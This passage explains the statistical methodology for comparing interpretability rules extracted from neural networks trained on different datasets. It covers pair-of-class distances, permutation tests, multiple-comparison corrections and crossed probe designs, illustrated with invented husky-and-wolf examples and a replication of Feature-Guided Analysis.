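Suppose one tree puts photographs 1 and 2 in one leaf and 3 and 4 in another, while a second tree puts 1, 2 and 3 in one leaf and 4 in another. Both trees keep 1 and 2 together and separate 4 from 1 and from 2, so they agree on three of the six pairs, and the index is 3/6, or 0.5. Like class pairs, the index doesn't require matching leaves or neurons.

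*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 surrogate and rule-extraction methods on 11 simulations and 67 real datasets. It checked whether the methods used the same variables as the forest, but left stability across runs for future work. In a simulation where the answer depended on a combination of two variables, RuleFit reproduced the forest's predictions best but matched its use of variables poorly. A study that repeats training runs should therefore record which variables the rules contain as well as how the rules classify.

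SIRUS, one of the 12 methods, is designed to produce stable rules. It grows many trees, restricts where they can split so that the same paths recur, and keeps only the rules that appear often enough. A researcher could likewise keep only the rules that recur across probe samples or training runs, but might lose real patterns that appear less often.

### The replication of Feature-Guided Analysis

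Feature-Guided Analysis fits a decision tree to neuron activations to predict whether an input has a chosen feature. The feature can be a group of classes, such as "2 or 7", so the method can produce shared-class rules for groups specified beforehand. It discards every leaf with an exception among the training images and keeps the largest of the rest.

In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on new data. They could not repeat the original experiments because one benchmark belonged to Boeing and the original team had not shared the retrained network for the other. They rebuilt the method by adapting Prophecy and applied it to MNIST digits and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma.

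Seven digit networks and five lymphoma networks were trained, each with a different part of the data left out. A rule's precision is the share of images matching the rule that have the feature, and its recall is the share of images with the feature that match the rule. Each figure is an average over one network's rules.

| | Digits, 7 networks | Lymphoma, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest precision on test images | 99.32% and 99.55% | 97.45% and 99.73% |
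| Lowest and highest recall on test images | 74.90% and 85.36% | 67.43% and 90.06% |

Precision was stable partly because the method accepts only leaves without exceptions. Recall varied much more. Formica and colleagues attribute this to the choice of training and test data, but their design cannot establish that. Any two of the digit training sets share 50,000 of their 60,000 images, and the networks probably also started from different weights. Separating the effect of the data from that of the starting weights would require training several networks on each training set.

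The same study contains a hint that retraining alone can matter. For a later experiment, the researchers had to retrain one digit network to work with an older version of its software. Both the original and the retrained network have published recall figures for four groups of digits.

| Rule for | Recall, first network | Recall, retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 7 | 75% | 93% |
| 6 or 9 | 80% | 88% |
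| 1, 4 or 7 | 90% | 93% |
| 0, 6, 8 or 9 | 50% | 71% |

This is only one retraining, and the software also changed, so the comparison does not isolate random variation. But if the two networks had learned from different collections of digits, the 18-point gap for "2 or 7" would have looked like an effect of the data.

### Comparing pairs of classes

A sound comparison starts by training several networks on each dataset. For each network, the researcher lists the pairs of classes that appear together in at least one rule. A rule for three classes counts as three pairs. Because the list contains only class names, networks can be compared even if their rules use different neurons, as long as they have the same label set or the comparison is limited to the classes they share. The list omits how many neurons two classes share and whether a network splits one class into several groups.

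In the following invented example, the datasets for G and S also contain foxes, and a researcher trains three networks on each.

| Network | Husky and malamute | Husky and wolf | Husky and fox | Wolf and fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| G2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| G3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| S1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| S2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| S3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

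The remaining two pairs, malamute and wolf and malamute and fox, share no rule in any network. The distance between two networks is the number of pairs on which they differ. Within each dataset, the three distances are 1, 1 and 2. The distances between the datasets are:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| G2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| G3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the researcher had trained only one network per dataset, the distance between the two networks could have been 4 (G1 and S2) or 1 (G3 and S3). A distance of 1 is smaller than the distance between G2 and G3, which were trained on the same photographs.

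With all six networks, the comparison can use averages:

T = average distance between datasets − average distance within datasets

Here T = 21/9 − 8/6 = 1.00, so networks trained on different datasets differ, on average, by one more pair than networks trained on the same dataset.

With hundreds of classes, most pairs of classes never share a rule, so counting pairs absent from both networks' lists as agreements would make all networks look alike. One minus the Jaccard index is then a better distance because it ignores those pairs.

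### The permutation test

If the choice of dataset made no difference, any three of the six networks could equally well have been labeled G and the other three S. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to assign the labels. A permutation test calculates T for each assignment and counts how many values are at least as large as the observed one.

In the example, T is 1.00 for the real assignment and for its mirror image, which swaps the two labels for every network. The next highest value is 0.44, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. It could not have been smaller, because T is symmetric and the mirror image always ties with the original.

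| Networks per dataset | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

One network per dataset allows no meaningful test. With three per dataset, a test using this statistic cannot reach the common significance threshold of 0.05, however different the groups are. Five per dataset is a reasonable minimum, though detecting a small effect may take many more.

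The relevant sample size is the number of networks. Testing the same two networks on another 10,000 photographs describes those two more precisely but gives no information about how a third would turn out.

The test also assumes that each network has its own independent starting weights. If the researcher uses each set of starting weights once per dataset, as Mehrer and colleagues did for the halves of CIFAR-10, the labels may be swapped only within each pair of networks. With five pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments and the smallest p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the researcher needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05. Pairing is worthwhile only if sharing starting weights makes the networks noticeably more alike.

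Even a very small p-value applies only to the collections the researcher used. If all the S networks learned from the same 3,000 photographs, the cause could be a peculiarity of those photographs rather than snow in general. If each network instead gets its own random sample from a larger collection, the variation within a dataset also reflects the choice of photographs. Results from the halves of CIFAR-10 suggest that this choice can matter as much as the starting weights.

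### Searching through many pairs

A researcher who picks the most striking pair after seeing the results should use a p-value that accounts for all the pairs. In the invented example, the husky and the malamute share a rule in all three G networks but only one S network. For this pair alone, a gap that large, in either direction, occurs in 8 of the 20 assignments, so p = 0.40. A gap that large occurs for at least one of the pairs in 16 of the 20, so the p-value that accounts for all the pairs is 0.80.

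This calculation extends to any number of pairs. For each assignment of the labels, the researcher finds the largest gap among all the pairs, then counts how often that gap is at least as large as the largest real one. A simpler alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Twenty classes make 190 pairs, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00026. A two-sided test would need eight networks per dataset to reach that threshold, even for a pair that shares a rule in every network trained on one dataset and in none trained on the other.

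Another solution is to explore with one set of networks and confirm with another. The researcher uses the first set to choose a pair and a direction, for example that S networks group the husky with the wolf more often than G networks do, then trains new networks and tests only that prediction. Because the direction is fixed in advance, the opposite result no longer counts as equally extreme, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 with three new networks per dataset and 1/70 with four.

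Some methods find accurate rules for almost any group of classes. Formica and colleagues tried all 375 groups of two, three or four digits. Their rule for "1 or 6" had a recall of 94% on test images, higher than the 88% for "6 or 9", although 1 and 6 hardly look alike. Finding a shared-class rule may therefore mean little, and researchers comparing two datasets should check whether the rule recurs more often with one than with the other.

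### Crossed probe datasets

A permutation test can show that two groups of networks produce different rules, but the difference may come from something other than their training, such as the probe photographs. In another invented example, a researcher trains five networks on each dataset, probes all ten with new photographs of both kinds, and counts the networks in which the husky and the wolf share a rule.

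| | Probed with G-style photographs | Probed with S-style photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on G | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Trained on S | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

When probed with the same photographs, the two groups differ by only one network. Both groups apparently have neurons that respond to snow, whether a husky or a wolf is standing in it. Probing each group only with its own kind of photograph would instead give 0 of 5 networks in one group and 5 of 5 in the other. If this were the only pair tested, the p-value would be 2/252, or 0.008, and the researcher would probably attribute the difference to the training data.

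An effect of training should appear as a difference between rows within the same column. Mehrer and colleagues followed this principle when they compared networks trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10, using the same test photographs from all ten classes for every network. If the rules contain named kernels, the names also need to come from the same probe photographs for every network being compared, because they too depend on those photographs.

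### Matched datasets and untrained networks

The training datasets should differ only in the property under study. A smaller dataset may produce less accurate networks, an extra class can change the rules for the other classes, and a different image source can provide a shortcut, as the COVID-19 collections did. Mehrer and colleagues kept the numbers of classes and images equal across the datasets by splitting one collection.

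A researcher studying snow could similarly draw both datasets from one large pool of animal photographs, with equal numbers of each animal. In one dataset, 50% of the huskies and wolves would stand in snow, and in the other, 90%. A third dataset with 70% would make the test stronger, because the husky and the wolf should share rules more often as the percentage in snow rises.

The network design, training method and number of passes through the data should also match, since these can affect how networks vary. The extraction settings should match too, and the rules should have similar fidelity in both groups, because poorly fitting rules can differ even when the networks do not.

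Finally, the researcher can extract rules from untrained networks of the same design. Random kernels also respond to brightness and colour, so an untrained network might have neurons that are on for most photographs with white backgrounds. If untrained networks group the husky with the wolf as often as the trained S networks do, the rule is not evidence of learning. An untrained network's answers are meaningless, so the rules in this control should use the photographs' true labels. For a fair comparison, the researcher also needs to extract rules from the trained networks a second time, using true labels.

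Untrained networks also provide a baseline for judging how similar trained networks are, as they did in the redescription experiment by Mihelčić and colleagues. Mehrer and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that trained networks resembled one another more than random ones did, even when they had learned from different sets of objects. Some rules should therefore recur across datasets because the networks learned similar tasks, and a comparison has to look for differences beyond these shared rules.
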